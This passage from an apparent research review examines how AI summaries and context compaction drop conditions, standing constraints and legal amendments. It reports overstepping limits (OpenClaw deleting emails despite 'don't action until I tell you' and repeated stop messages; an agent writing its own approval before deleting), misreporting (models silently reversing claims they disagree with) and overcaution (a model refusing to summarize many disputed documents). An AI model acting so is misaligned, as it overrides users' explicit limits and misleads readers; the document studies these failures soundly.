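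Some records kept a condition but made it vague. In another essay, Amara writes postcards to a childhood teacher only when she is in her hometown. The retrieved record read "only during certain visits to places". This is accurate, but nobody could use it to decide whether she would write one from a beach resort. The missing detail was elsewhere in the store, so Garg and colleagues counted this as a retrieval failure.

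In other records, "only" became "usually". A dog named Nacho performs his barking routine only on the upstairs balcony, but according to the record he "usually" begins it there. Asked about a time when Nacho was downstairs, the model predicted that he would probably run up to the balcony and bark. Garg and colleagues blamed the model's reasoning, because the record did mention the balcony. But "usually" had already weakened the rule, so the judge may have attributed too few errors to summarization. This error is the reverse of hardening. A similar change would turn "Never refund gift cards" into "gift cards are not usually refundable", and an assistant might then make exceptions that the manager had ruled out.

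Using a stronger model to write the records left accuracy about the same on most tasks and sometimes lowered it, partly because the stronger models wrote longer records that filled the assistant's prompt with irrelevant detail. Garg and colleagues conclude that the design of these systems limits them more than the intelligence of their models does. That may be too strong, since the models they compared included small ones such as GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, and today's most capable models might do better. Retrieving more records helped little when summarization was the main problem, which makes sense if none of the records contained the condition.

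#### Keeping the original words

Storing every conversation word for word avoids these losses, because no condition can be dropped when a conversation is saved. Garg and colleagues included a system that did this and then searched for the conversations most similar to the question. Its best results were on the conditional habits. Across all the tests, it often beat at least one of the four memory systems but almost never all of them.

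It was weak at finding everything a question required. It did worst when the answer depended on several facts from separate conversations, because nothing in the store connected them. A search could therefore return the receipts rule without the message that suspended it. Whole conversations also take up far more of the prompt than short records. Only A-MEM, which writes long descriptive notes, used a similar amount of text.

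The verbatim store in Kwon's study preserved the casual wording of the note about Alice, but only Claude Sonnet 4.6 took that wording as a reason to escalate. The other four models granted the requests as readily as they did with the rewritten records. Original wording helps only if the assistant retrieves all the relevant messages and notices how tentative they are.

Systems that condense many records into summaries have the opposite problem. *DynamicMem* (2026) reports that MemoryOS, which compacts its logs into several layers of summary, tends to return a general description when a question needs one specific entry. In the support manager's case, it might return "the company is cautious about refunds", which is true but not enough for the assistant to decide whether to approve a $120 refund.

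### What wrong summaries do to people's memory

A wrong summary can change what people remember, so even someone who took part in the original conversation may miss these errors. If the manager only considered a $200 refund threshold but later reads "the refund threshold is $200", they might come to remember having set it.

Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026), in *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, showed people a short animated video of a car hitting a pedestrian at a junction with either a stop sign or a yield sign. One to two days later, each person read a summary that named either the sign they had seen or the other one, and then answered questions about the original video. According to Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026), 83.6% of those who read an accurate summary identified the right sign, compared with 44.8% of those who read a misleading one.

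There were only two possible answers, so the second group did slightly worse than chance. Participants remembered other details of the video well, averaging 91.4% on eleven questions about them, according to *Erroneous AI Summaries Can Distort Memories of Events* (Khusainov, 2026), a Russian news report on the study.

Telling people that an AI had written the summary did not protect them. Among those who read a misleading version, 46.3% of people who believed an AI wrote it got the road sign right, compared with 43.4% of those who believed a professional transcriber did. This is a little surprising. *Probing Stability-Plasticity Tradeoffs in Agent Memory through Cognitive Experimental Paradigms* (2026) summarizes earlier research on human memory as finding that people absorb fewer misleading details from sources they consider unreliable. Perhaps the participants did not consider an AI less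 reliable than a transcriber. They may also have had no reason to doubt a detail as ordinary as a road sign.

The gap of almost 39 points probably overstates the harm. The accurate summaries reminded people of the correct sign, so the comparison combines the help from a true reminder with the damage from a false one. People also answered the questions just after reading. SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) describes a 1978 experiment by Elizabeth Loftus and colleagues in which misleading information did more damage when people received it just before a memory test than just after the event. The effect of a summary might therefore fade with time.

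The researchers inserted the wrong sign themselves, so the experiment does not show how often models' own errors alter people's memories. In a separate part of the study, they asked ChatGPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite for 20 summaries of the two videos, and 19 left out the collision. This test used only two clips and one prompt, so it provides little evidence about AI summaries in general. A witness would also notice such a large omission more easily than a changed sign.

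Readers may also underestimate how much a summary affects them. In *First Impressions* (2026), participants made decisions using an AI summary and user reviews. Most said they trusted the reviews more, but the AI summary was the more influential source about twice as often as participants ranked it that way.

None of these studies tested people's memory of instructions. A manager would probably remember their own decision better than a stranger remembers a road sign, and could look up the original messages. The risk is greater for details the manager barely considered at the time, such as whether receipts were required for every refund or only for those above $50.

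How an assistant asks for confirmation could also matter. MIT Media Lab's *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* describes an experiment in which chatbots altered witnesses' accounts of a robbery by asking leading questions. An assistant that asks, "Should I keep using the $200 threshold?" is asking a similarly leading question. It would be better to show the manager the message about $200 and ask whether they had made a decision.

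## Standing constraints lost when an agent's history is compacted

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, to look through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent started deleting emails anyway. Yue wrote "Do not do that", then "Stop don't do anything", then "STOP OPENCLAW", and then ran to the computer hosting the agent to shut it down.

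Willison (2026) reproduces Yue's posts about the episode. The same instruction had worked on a small test inbox, for weeks according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, and in the process, she wrote, "it lost my original instruction". *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake".

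Her explanation is plausible, but she is its only source. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) attributes it to her, and none of these accounts reproduces the summary the agent was working from. Compaction also doesn't explain why the agent ignored three new messages telling it to stop. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, readers told Yue that OpenClaw has a built-in command, the plain word "stop", which none of her messages matched exactly.

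### How compaction works

A model can read only a limited number of tokens at once, and this limit is its context window. Everything an agent reads takes up space in the window, including the text of each email and the output of each command. Anthropic's *Compaction*, a guide for developers, describes a typical process for freeing up space:

1. **Trigger.** Software counts the tokens in the history and starts compaction when they reach a threshold. If ℓ(H) is the length of the history H, L is the size of the window and α is a chosen fraction, compaction starts when ℓ(H) ≥ αL. Anthropic's default is a fixed 150,000 tokens. A testing tool from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, uses α = 0.9.
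2. **Summary.** The model receives the history with a prompt asking for a summary. Anthropic's default prompt asks for anything helpful for continuing the task, "including the state, next steps, learnings etc." It does not mention the user's rules.
3. **Replacement.** The software removes the old messages and puts the summary in their place.
4. **Continuation.** The model carries on from the summary. If an instruction is not in it, the model has no sign that the instruction ever existed.

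OpenClaw keeps the latest messages word for word by default, and Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes this as an option. But this protects only recent instructions, and Yue gave hers before the agent had read the inbox. Anthropic also suggests that developers write their own prompt if the default summary drops something needed later, but this helps only if they know in advance what will be needed.

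### An experiment modelled on the incident

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They gave it a mailbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens) and asked it to suggest deletions but not act until told to. The deletion tool required no separate approval, so the instruction was the only safeguard.

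The researchers compacted each of 20 histories once, when it passed 100,000 tokens. They used OpenClaw's summarizing prompt, known as Pi, which has a heading for "Constraints & Preferences". A scripted user then continued each history with five different phrases, such as "Keep going", making 100 sessions. The user never authorized a deletion.

The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but afterwards it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions. In one session, the summary had changed the task to deleting promotional and spam emails, and the agent deleted ten.

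The instruction was kept in the summaries used in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted emails in 2 of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). The comparison is weaker than it looks because the 100 sessions shared 20 summaries, and only five of those kept the instruction.

The researchers also repeated all 100 continuations with the instruction restated in the first message after compaction, and the number of sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. The summaries and mailboxes were the same, so this is the best evidence that the missing words mattered. But restating the instruction did not always prevent deletions. In one failed session, the agent wrote its own statement of approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation while calling the deletion tool, and eventually deleted eight emails.

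No session continued past 100,000 tokens without compaction, so some of the deletions might have happened anyway as the agent got further into the task.

### How many constraints survive

Wang and colleagues call standing constraints "side constraints". For a larger test, they wrote 15 of them, such as using metric units or never opening a confidential folder, each beginning "For the rest of this session". They added one at a time to the user's first message in long histories from everyday chats, agents using tools, and agents doing research.

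GPT-5.4 then judged whether the compacted text still stated the constraint. A person checked 50 of its verdicts and agreed with all of them. The table shows retention in percent.

| Compaction method | Chat | Tool use | Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the last five turns | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (keeps selected words) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic prompt | 2.0 | 12.5 | 3.6 |
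| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic prompt | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic prompt | 1.3 | 18.5 | 8.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Pi prompt | 0.0 | 36.3 | 19.6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Anthropic prompt | 28.3 | 53.7 | 26.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Pi prompt | 6.7 | 88.4 | 98.0 |

The study's headline figure, that 17% of constraints survived on average, is the unweighted mean of these 24 cells and doesn't describe any particular system. The two methods that don't write summaries kept almost nothing. One of them keeps only the last five turns, so it drops instructions given in the first message. The three open-weight models averaged 9%, while GPT-5.4 mini averaged 50%, even though its histories were longer (about 220,000 tokens, against 100,000 for the others).

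The Pi prompt mostly did better than Anthropic's, presumably because it has a heading for constraints, but it did worse on chats. The researchers built each chat history by joining conversations, 128 on average, so hundreds of messages on other subjects followed the constraint. Few real conversations are so disjointed. The research histories for the open-weight models were single, unbroken tasks, but most constraints disappeared from those too.

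The researchers also tested 126 constraints that people wrote in real software requests on GitHub, such as an instruction to ignore a certain kind of error message. The best method, gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt, retained 28.6% of them. Keeping only the last five turns retained 17.5%, because agents sometimes repeated the constraint while they worked. The researchers did not report results for GPT-5.4 mini on this set.

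### From retention to behaviour

An agent may ignore a constraint that its summary contains, or happen to comply with one that its summary omits. To measure what difference the constraint made, Wang and colleagues gave gpt-oss-120b a choice between two actions, only one of which complied. They then calculated effective retention:

ER = (p_compacted − p_never) / (p_restated − p_never)

Here p is the share of compliant choices. In p_compacted, the model works from the compacted history. In p_never, it has a full history that never included the constraint. In p_restated, the researchers add the constraint after the compacted history, just before the question. An ER of 1 means the constraint works as well as if the user had just repeated it, and an ER of 0 means it makes no difference.

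For gpt-oss-120b with the Pi prompt on tool use, the calculation is

ER = (60.7 − 46.1) / (98.4 − 46.1) ≈ 0.28.

The model's raw compliance was 60.7%, but it would have picked the compliant action 46.1% of the time even without the constraint. This was the best result for any open-weight model, and the others scored between 0 and 0.24.

Effective retention counts some failures against compaction that compaction did not cause. On tool use, the model complied only 65.1% of the time when it had the full history, including the constraint, and 60.7% after compaction. The full histories would score roughly 0.2 to 0.5 on effective retention, depending on the source. Even without compaction, a constraint 100,000 tokens back has much less influence than one the user has just repeated.

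Compaction reduced compliance far more when the model could write its own replies and call tools than when it answered multiple-choice questions. On six constraints that suited this test, compliance was 73% with the full history and 32% with the compacted one. It was 28% when nobody had given the constraint, so after compaction the constraint had almost no effect. In one case, the user had told the agent to draft emails but never send them, and after compaction it sent one. These results deserve more weight than the multiple-choice results because the test is closer to real work, although it covered few constraints and one model.

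### What makes a constraint more likely to survive

Retention drops sharply as histories get longer. On tool use, it reached about 90% for histories of 10,000 tokens, but the best open-weight result at 100,000 tokens was 36%. The summaries were about the same length for both, usually between 350 and 860 tokens, so those of the longer histories had to cover ten times as much material and had less room for each instruction.

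Retention also depended on where the constraint appeared. With gpt-oss-120b and the Pi prompt, retention on tool use rose from 36% for a constraint in the first user message to 57% in the middle and 80% in the last. The researchers think this is because the summarizing prompt comes at the end, and models follow instructions better when the relevant text is nearby. Halving the history raised retention by 23 points for the first message and 1 point for the last, which supports this explanation. People tend to give standing constraints at the start, where retention was lowest.

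Users can make a constraint more likely to survive compaction, but only to a limited extent. In the chat histories, retention rose quickly over the first ten or so repetitions of a constraint and levelled off by around 30. For tool use, putting "This is an important constraint" before the constraint raised retention from 24% to 38% with the Pi prompt and from 9% to 22% with Anthropic's. Also adding "For the rest of this session" made little difference.

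The type of constraint had a smaller and less consistent effect. Preferences between equally good options, such as metric over imperial units, generally survived best, at 36% with the Pi prompt. Instructions about process, such as searching the web before answering, generally survived worst. Limits on actions, such as "wait for my go-ahead", survived as badly or worse in several tests. Changing the prompt and adding a separate tool to extract constraints raised retention further.

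### Loss over successive compactions

A long task may require many compactions. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied this with stronger models on ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild an existing program from its documentation and a copy it can run but not read. The agent must not copy the existing program, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation.

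The rules appear once, in the first message, so they stay in the agent's context only if each summary includes them. The summarizing prompt has an explicit instruction to list constraints that should persist, but the models still left many out.

| Model | Average rules missing (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
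| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

Averaged over the models, the summaries were missing 0.92 rules after the first compaction, 1.93 after the tenth, 2.41 after the fifteenth and 2.65 after the thirtieth. Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether rules were missing. A researcher who labelled 110 of the summaries mostly agreed with it. Where they differed, Claude Sonnet 5 had usually been too lenient, so the true losses may be slightly larger.

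Each summary is based on the one before it, so once a rule is missing, nothing in the agent's context can bring it back. Similarly, hedges rarely returned once a model's paraphrase had dropped them. The first compaction kept 69% of the rules, and 36% survived ten compactions. If every compaction had kept 69% of the remaining rules, only about 2% (0.69¹⁰) would have survived, so later compactions dropped a smaller share on average.

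Later compactions therefore caused less loss than the first. After the first, an average loss of only about 7% per compaction is enough to reach that figure. One likely reason is that a rule is easier to notice in a short summary than at the start of a history of 160,000 tokens or more.

Even the slower rise comes partly from averaging across models. With compaction set to start at 160,000 tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 compacted about 5 times per run, GPT-5.4 about 15 times and GPT-5.3-Codex about 28 times. The averages for late compactions therefore come mostly from the two models that lose the most rules. The curve for a single model would probably be flatter than the combined one and start at a very different level.

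### Why one study finds 17% and another 81%

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people worked with Claude Code. They used a model to extract 269 constraints that users had given before a compaction, and another model call to check whether the next summary preserved them. By this check, the summaries preserved 81% of the constraints. With a stricter judge model from a different developer, the figure was about 75%.

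The summaries omitted 36% of process instructions, such as pausing for review between phases, and 37% of scope exclusions, such as leaving a particular file alone. They omitted only 6% of feature requirements, which specify what to build. Yue's instruction to wait for approval is closest to a process instruction.

This explains part of the gap between the two studies. Feature requirements made up more than a third of the constraints in the coding sessions, and a summary of unfinished work has to describe what the agent is building. Wang and colleagues tested constraints that the agent could drop and still finish the task. Their 17% is therefore more fairly compared with the roughly 64% of process instructions and scope exclusions that survived in the coding sessions.

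The choice of model probably accounts for more of the gap between the studies. On ProgramBench, every model had the same rules and prompt, but the summaries contained on average 9% of the rules for GPT-5.3-Codex, 41% for GPT-5.4 and 83% for Claude Opus 4.6. That range is wider than the gap between the studies, and most of the models behind the 17% figure were small.

Context length is a less convincing explanation. Wang and colleagues compacted at 100,000 tokens, or 220,000 for GPT-5.4 mini. Salle and colleagues used thresholds from 160,000 to 380,000 on ProgramBench, and Claude Opus 4.6 still kept most of the rules. Claude Code compacted the real sessions at its own threshold, so their length was uncontrolled.

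Three other differences favoured the coding sessions. Users could give a constraint at any point, including shortly before the compaction, whereas Wang and colleagues normally put theirs in the first message. The extraction prompt kept only constraints that still applied to the current task. The judge counted a constraint as preserved if the summary "clearly implies" it, a looser standard than in the other study.

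People's real wording does not seem to explain the difference, because the constraints from GitHub were real too and at most 28.6% survived. The real sessions are the better guide for a capable coding assistant, but there were only 44 of them. They also cover only one compaction for each constraint, so a user whose assistant compacts ten times should expect fewer constraints to survive.

### Why task scores hide the loss

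An agent can lose its rules and still do well on its task. Salle and colleagues varied the compaction threshold from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens on three benchmarks. GPT-5.4 compacted its history about 15 times per run at the lowest threshold and twice at the highest, but its scores hardly changed. The same was true of Claude Opus 4.6's scores. Only GPT-5.3-Codex did clearly worse, scoring 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on a test of reproducing research papers.

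The researchers attribute this to the benchmarks having a fixed goal and letting the agent save its work as files. If a summary omits some detail of the program, the agent can open the file to find it, but the rules exist only in the conversation. In the refund example, an assistant could look up which customers it had already paid, but the payment records would not include the rule "Never refund gift cards". It could then break that rule while answering every customer promptly and looking as productive as before.

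Salle and colleagues suspect that this is also why models omit rules from summaries. A model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the rules, though not correctly. The difference between feature requirements and process instructions fits this explanation, but nobody has tested the explanation directly.

When the researchers gave a score of zero to every run that broke a rule, scores fell as compactions increased. Runs with no compaction scored 0.03 below the average for their task, and those with 32 or more scored 0.28 below. But runs with more compactions were also longer, which gave the agent more time to break a rule, and each group had few violations.

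### Whether agents break the rules they lose

In their main analysis, Salle and colleagues state that agents began breaking rules on ProgramBench before the first compaction, so the loss of the rules could not have started it. Their detailed count supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6, which broke a rule before any compaction in 10 of its 12 violating runs. GPT-5.4 did so in 1 of 11, and GPT-5.3-Codex in 0 of 10. Most of the two GPT models' violations came after a summary that had dropped the broken rule.

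That timing proves little, because these two models dropped most rules at almost every compaction. Salle and colleagues therefore excluded runs with earlier violations and counted violations between each compaction and the next. Agents broke 0.6% of the rules that the latest summary had dropped and 0.3% of those it had kept. With only 26 violations, the difference could easily be due to chance.

The coding sessions gave a similar result. Among the constraints that became relevant again, agents violated 7 of the 24 that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%). This difference could also be due to chance. Half of the dropped constraints never became relevant again.

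The inbox experiment gives stronger evidence of harm, probably because the task led towards the forbidden action. If an agent has spent an hour listing emails to delete and is then told to "keep going", the obvious next step is to delete them. An agent writing a program has little reason to copy the original unless it gets stuck. Losing a constraint is therefore most dangerous when it was the only thing stopping the agent from taking the task to its natural conclusion, as with "don't delete anything until I confirm".

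### Constraints that change

Neither study tested instructions that the user later reversed. In the tests by Wang and colleagues, no user revised or revoked a constraint. Salle and colleagues told the extracting model to leave out constraints that the user had revoked or replaced, and they list sessions with changing instructions as future work.

The retention measures in both studies would also miss the error when a summary keeps a rule but omits its reversal, such as a receipt requirement without its suspension. If Yue had approved the deletions and the summary still included the instruction to wait, the measures would count that as a success. That error would only delay her, but a summary that kept an approval and dropped its withdrawal, as in Chu's example of Ben Mehta, could lead an agent to do something its principal had just forbidden.

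## Digests of laws, policies and their amendments

Laws change more formally than a manager's instructions do. Legislators specify exactly which words they are changing and usually when the change takes effect, so a reader rarely has to guess what an amendment refers to. But an amendment often makes no sense without the law it amends, and that law may remain unchanged for months after the vote.

### How formal rules change

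The most precise method is textual substitution, in which the amending law replaces certain words in an existing provision. *LaMandement* (Gesnouin, Tannier and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a French example from October 2023. Several members of the National Assembly wanted to raise a tax-free allowance for employees who cycle or share a car to work. Their amendment replaced "€500" with "€600" at its first occurrence in one paragraph of the tax code, "€200" with "€300" in the same paragraph, and "€800" with "€1,000" in the next.

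Those instructions contain no reference to bicycles. A summarizer has to find the purpose in the tax code or in the explanatory note, which the amendment's supporters wrote to argue for the change. The amendment also failed, so a digest that read "The allowance is €1,000" would have presented a proposal as law.

Repealing a provision removes it without necessarily replacing it, and repealing the repeal may not bring it back. Under the United Kingdom's Interpretation Act 1978, for example, the old rule returns only if Parliament adds words reviving it. In the refund example, by contrast, the receipts rule returns automatically when the audit ends.

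Three kinds of provision control timing. A commencement provision sets the date when a change starts, and different sections of one law can start on different dates. Transitional provisions settle which version applies to cases that straddle that date, such as a contract signed before it and carried out afterwards. An expiry provision, or sunset clause, ends a rule automatically. Drafters often put these provisions at the end of a law, far from the rules they control, so a summarizer that focuses on the main sections can easily miss them.

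Companies more often reissue a whole policy with a new effective date. The new version can be understood on its own, but it may not show what has changed. An accurate digest of it could therefore omit that customers have lost a right they had under the previous version.

### One amendment and three wrong digests

Suppose section 8 of an invented consumer law reads, "A shop may refund a customer who returns unused goods within 14 days." In December 2026, parliament passes this amendment:

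1. In section 8, for "may" substitute "must".
2. At the end of section 8, insert "unless the shop made the goods to order".
3. This Act comes into force on 1 July 2027.
4. Section 8 continues to apply without these changes to goods that a customer bought before that date.

A summarizer could reasonably write either of two digests. A digest of the amending law explains the change: "Shops will have to refund unused goods that customers buy from 1 July 2027 and return within 14 days, unless the goods were made to order. For anything bought earlier, refunds remain optional."

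A digest of the law as it stands in December 2026 gives the current rule: "Shops may refund unused goods that customers return within 14 days, but they don't have to." Adding that the rule will change in July would help readers. A digest of the law after that change would also be correct, but a reader who mistook it for a digest of the current law would get today's rule wrong.

The digests in the next table are wrong in ways that are easy to miss.

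| Wrong digest | Error | Possible result |
|---|---|---|
| Shops must refund unused goods returned within 14 days, unless they made them to order. | No start date | In December 2026, a customer demands a refund that the shop does not owe. |
| From 1 July 2027, shops must refund all unused goods returned within 14 days. | No exception | A tailor refunds a made-to-measure suit because the digest appears to require it. |
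| From 1 July 2027, shops may refund unused goods returned within 14 days, unless they made them to order. | The old verb | A shop refuses a refund that it owes. |

The first digest closely matches the future wording of section 8, so a check for a supporting passage would accept it. The old verb in the third digest also distorts the exception. "Must refund unless" frees a shop from the duty to refund goods made to order, but "may refund unless" sounds like a ban on refunding them.

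All three omit the transitional rule. If a customer buys a kettle on 28 June 2027 and returns it on 5 July, the new section 8 is in force by then, but the shop can still refuse a refund because the purchase predates the section. A digest therefore needs to specify which event the start date applies to, in this case the purchase.

### LLaMandement and the French parliament

An early official system for summarizing amendments came from the French government. Officials there have to process thousands of proposed amendments to a single bill. They assign each one to the right ministry, look for similar past amendments, summarize it and help prepare the government's response. They have 24 to 48 hours to send out a table of positions on every amendment before ministries meet to discuss them, according to *Peut-on compter sur l’intelligence artificielle ?*, a slide presentation by the French public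 finances directorate (DGFiP).

Gesnouin and colleagues, most of whom worked at the directorate, built LLaMandement to write the summaries. They started with LLaMA, an open-weight model from Meta. They trained it on 15,397 amendments from 2023 bills, each paired with a government drafter's summary from the bench memoranda, the briefing files that ministers use during debates. The training adjusted about 0.4% of the weights in the 13-billion-parameter version.

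The team also tested a larger LLaMA model without this training. Its prompt asked for one neutral sentence that began with an infinitive verb and kept the legal vocabulary and important figures. The infinitive helps keep a proposed change from being presented as current law, because "Increase the exemption to 50%" reads as a proposal, while "The exemption is 50%" does not.

A single sentence can include exceptions and dates, though it has little room for them. One of the human summaries in the prompt describes a transitional rule that would keep a reduced tax rate for renovation work if the customer already had a quote and had paid a deposit before the rules changed.

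To evaluate the models, ten experienced tax drafters marked summaries of 30 amendments without knowing who or what had written them. The researchers converted the marks to a scale of 0 to 20.

| Source of the summaries | Average mark | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Human drafters | 16.5 | 5.2 |
| LLaMA 70B, with examples in the prompt | 15.5 | 6.4 |
| LLaMandement 13B | 15.1 | 6.8 |
| LLaMandement 7B | 14.1 | 6.4 |
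| LLaMA 70B, without examples | 13.9 | 5.4 |
| mT5 (an older model) | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| T5 (an older model) | 1.0 | 3.4 |

LLaMandement came close to the human drafters on average, and a model several times its size did only slightly better. But the spread of marks also matters, because one wrong summary can mislead a minister. LLaMandement's marks averaged 15.1 out of 20 with a standard deviation of 6.8, which is possible only if some were about 6 or lower. At least some drafters therefore thought some of its summaries were poor. The human summaries also got some low marks, of about 9 or lower by the same calculation.

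The evaluation is direct evidence about summaries of amendments, but an overall mark, like the general scores for meeting summaries, can't show what was wrong. The evaluation gives no error rate for exceptions, dates, or whether something is required, allowed or forbidden. It also covered only summaries of proposals, and a model could summarize a proposal well but still fail to work out the resulting law.

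DGFiP's slides show how much two summaries of the same amendment can differ. Both describe a 66% tax credit, limited by income, for families with a relative in care. The first applies the credit to the costs a family "actually" bears for a home for dependent elderly people. The second refers to helping families pay for a retirement home, which sounds broader, and compares the rate to the one for charitable donations. The second is easier to read, but a family whose relative lives in an ordinary retirement home could wrongly conclude from it that they qualify.

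The directorate used LLaMandement on the 2024 finance bill. The team published the models, the training data and the summaries from the bill's first reading in the Senate. The slides describe the project as an exploration of generative AI's potential and give its summaries a slightly higher mark, 15.8. It is unclear whether ministries still use the system.

Official interest has since extended to general-purpose assistants. A report for the Assemblée nationale (2026), the lower house of parliament, includes a table of AI tools in use, in which ChatGPT accounts for 63.4% of responses and Le Chat, from the French company Mistral, for 18.2%. These figures measure use rather than accuracy, and according to the report, people chose Le Chat mostly for reasons of national sovereignty, not for its performance.

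The French government's public transformation directorate, DITP (2026), ran an experiment on how an AI assistant affects officials' work when they summarize a six-page document and answer a chain of emails. These are ordinary office tasks, so even excellent results would be weak evidence that the assistant can summarize an amendment.

### When the model remembers the old law

A well-known statute may appear many times in a model's training data. If someone then gives the model the amended version, the new text conflicts with what the model learned in training. This conflict could produce the third wrong digest, if the model repeated the "may" it had learned from the old section 8.

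Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2023), in *BLT*, tested a simple version of this problem. They gave models one or more sections of the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes, and asked for the exact text of one provision. In some tests, they had secretly made a small change to that provision, and the right answer was the altered text. They changed a number by one if the provision contained any. Otherwise, they changed a cross-reference, swapped "and" with "or", or swapped "shall" with "may", in that order of preference. If none of these was possible, they added "unless otherwise provided by section 101" at the start.

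Out of 1,000 altered provisions, GPT-4-turbo returned the original wording 44 times, Claude 2.1 did so 17 times, GPT-4o 10 times and Google's chat-bison 4 times. In those cases, a lawyer who pasted in the new law would have received the old wording without any warning.

Only a minority of errors repeated the original wording. In a test with 100 altered provisions and short prompts, GPT-4-turbo got 23 wrong, and 7 of those answers were the original wording. Many of the models' errors came from copying the wrong subsection. Longer prompts made all the models less accurate. With prompts of up to 4,000 tokens, Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 97% right and never returned the old wording in 100 cases. With prompts of up to 32,000 tokens, it got 56% right and returned the old wording in 6 cases out of 100.

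These results are now mainly of historical interest. All the models are obsolete, and the training data for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet may have included the test questions, because the researchers had published them online. The test also involved copying a provision, which is easier to score than a summary but doesn't require deciding what matters. The researchers swapped "shall" and "may" only when none of the more common changes was possible in a provision, so the totals are weak evidence of how well models notice a change between obligation and permission.

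In *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026) studied a broader version of the problem with newer models and actual summaries. They wrote 940 pairs of short documents. Both documents in a pair had the same structure and style and presented their main claim as the conclusion of a large study, but one made a claim that models generally accept and the other made a conflicting claim. They counted a summary as faithful if it reported the claim as written, even if it then added a separate disclaimer.

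The measure was the difference between the two versions:

FaithGap = (% faithful when the model agrees) − (% faithful when it disagrees).

When the prompt simply asked for a summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully summarized about 99% of the documents it agreed with and 66.7% of those it disagreed with. This gap of 32.3 percentage points was the largest among the models, and the smallest was 3.8 points.

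In this study, a model could fail visibly by refusing to summarize a document, or silently by reversing its claim. On safety-related subjects such as health misinformation, Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to summarize 46.6% of the documents it disagreed with and reversed the claim in only 1.3%. One version of Tulu 3, an open model, reversed the claim in 46.9%. Reversals are much more dangerous than refusals in a digest because they give the reader no reason to look up the law.

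The gap also varied widely by subject. In a test that asked for one-sentence answers instead of summaries, the average gap for the 19 open-weight models was 30.6 points on safety subjects, 9.5 on plain facts and mathematics, and 0.5 on matters of opinion, where models have no strong prior answer.

None of the study's ten categories covered law, so any comparison is a guess, but amendments are probably closest to the plain facts. If so, the risk should be greatest for famous rules that models have seen many times, and small for something like the support manager's refund messages, which no model saw in training. An amendment also states that it is changing the rule, which gives a model a reason to accept the new version, whereas the false documents gave no such reason.

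These findings may be compatible with those of Belem and colleagues, who found that models' beliefs about a scientific claim did not predict whether they worded it more strongly. The claims in that study came from real scientific papers, and models probably considered few of them plainly false. Belief may have little effect on how strongly a model words an ordinary finding, but a large effect when the model has to report something it believes is false.

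Some models summarized less faithfully when asked to reason first. With that prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 faithfully reported only 10.3% of the claims it disagreed with. It often described the document as a parody or a thought experiment. A model might similarly mistake a real law for a hypothetical one because the law is dated after the model's training ended, although the study did not test this.

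### May, must and must not

A digest that gets the verb wrong can state the opposite of a reader's legal position. Several studies are relevant to how models handle obligation, permission and prohibition, but only one of those described here produced summaries, which it made by copying sentences.

*What to Read in a Contract?* (Sancheti, Garimella and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that summarizes a lease separately for the tenant and the landlord. The system first finds the sentences that contain an obligation, an entitlement or a prohibition for the chosen party. A second model then compares the sentences in each category two at a time and ranks them by importance. The summary consists of the highest-ranked sentences from each category, copied word for word.

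Three lawyers compared sentences from 11 leases to provide training data for the ranking model. They saw four sentences at a time and chose the most and least important, and these choices were converted into about 293,000 pairwise comparisons. For tenants, a prohibition outranked an obligation in 54% of comparisons between the two, while for landlords, an entitlement outranked a prohibition in 56%. These slight preferences support the idea that one digest may not suit both parties.

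A system that copies sentences cannot change "may" to "must" in them. But if it copied the new section 8 of the invented law without the commencement provision, it would make nearly the same error as the first wrong digest.

The summarizer also drops the "no obligation" category from the researchers' earlier scheme, so a rule such as "Refunds up to $100 need no approval" has no obvious place in the summary. Yet this may be the rule employees consult most often.

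Models that rewrite laws and policies also have to recognize obligations. *Deontological Keyword Bias* (Park, Lee and Choi, 2025) tested whether models rely too much on words such as "must", "should" and "have to" when they do this. The researchers asked GPT-4o whether each of 445 everyday sentences that expressed no obligation was "deontic", both in its original form and with an obligation word added. It answered yes for 2% of the originals and 98% of the altered versions.

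A sentence containing "must" is arguably deontic, however trivial the duty, so the result is less serious than it looks. But the pattern persisted when the researchers asked about obligations in plainer terms. Obligation words also raised people's ratings, though less than GPT-4o's. On a scale from 0 (no obligation) to 5 (clear obligation), people's average rating for everyday sentences rose from 1.90 without an obligation word to 3.33 with one, while GPT-4o's rose from 0.10 to 4.90.

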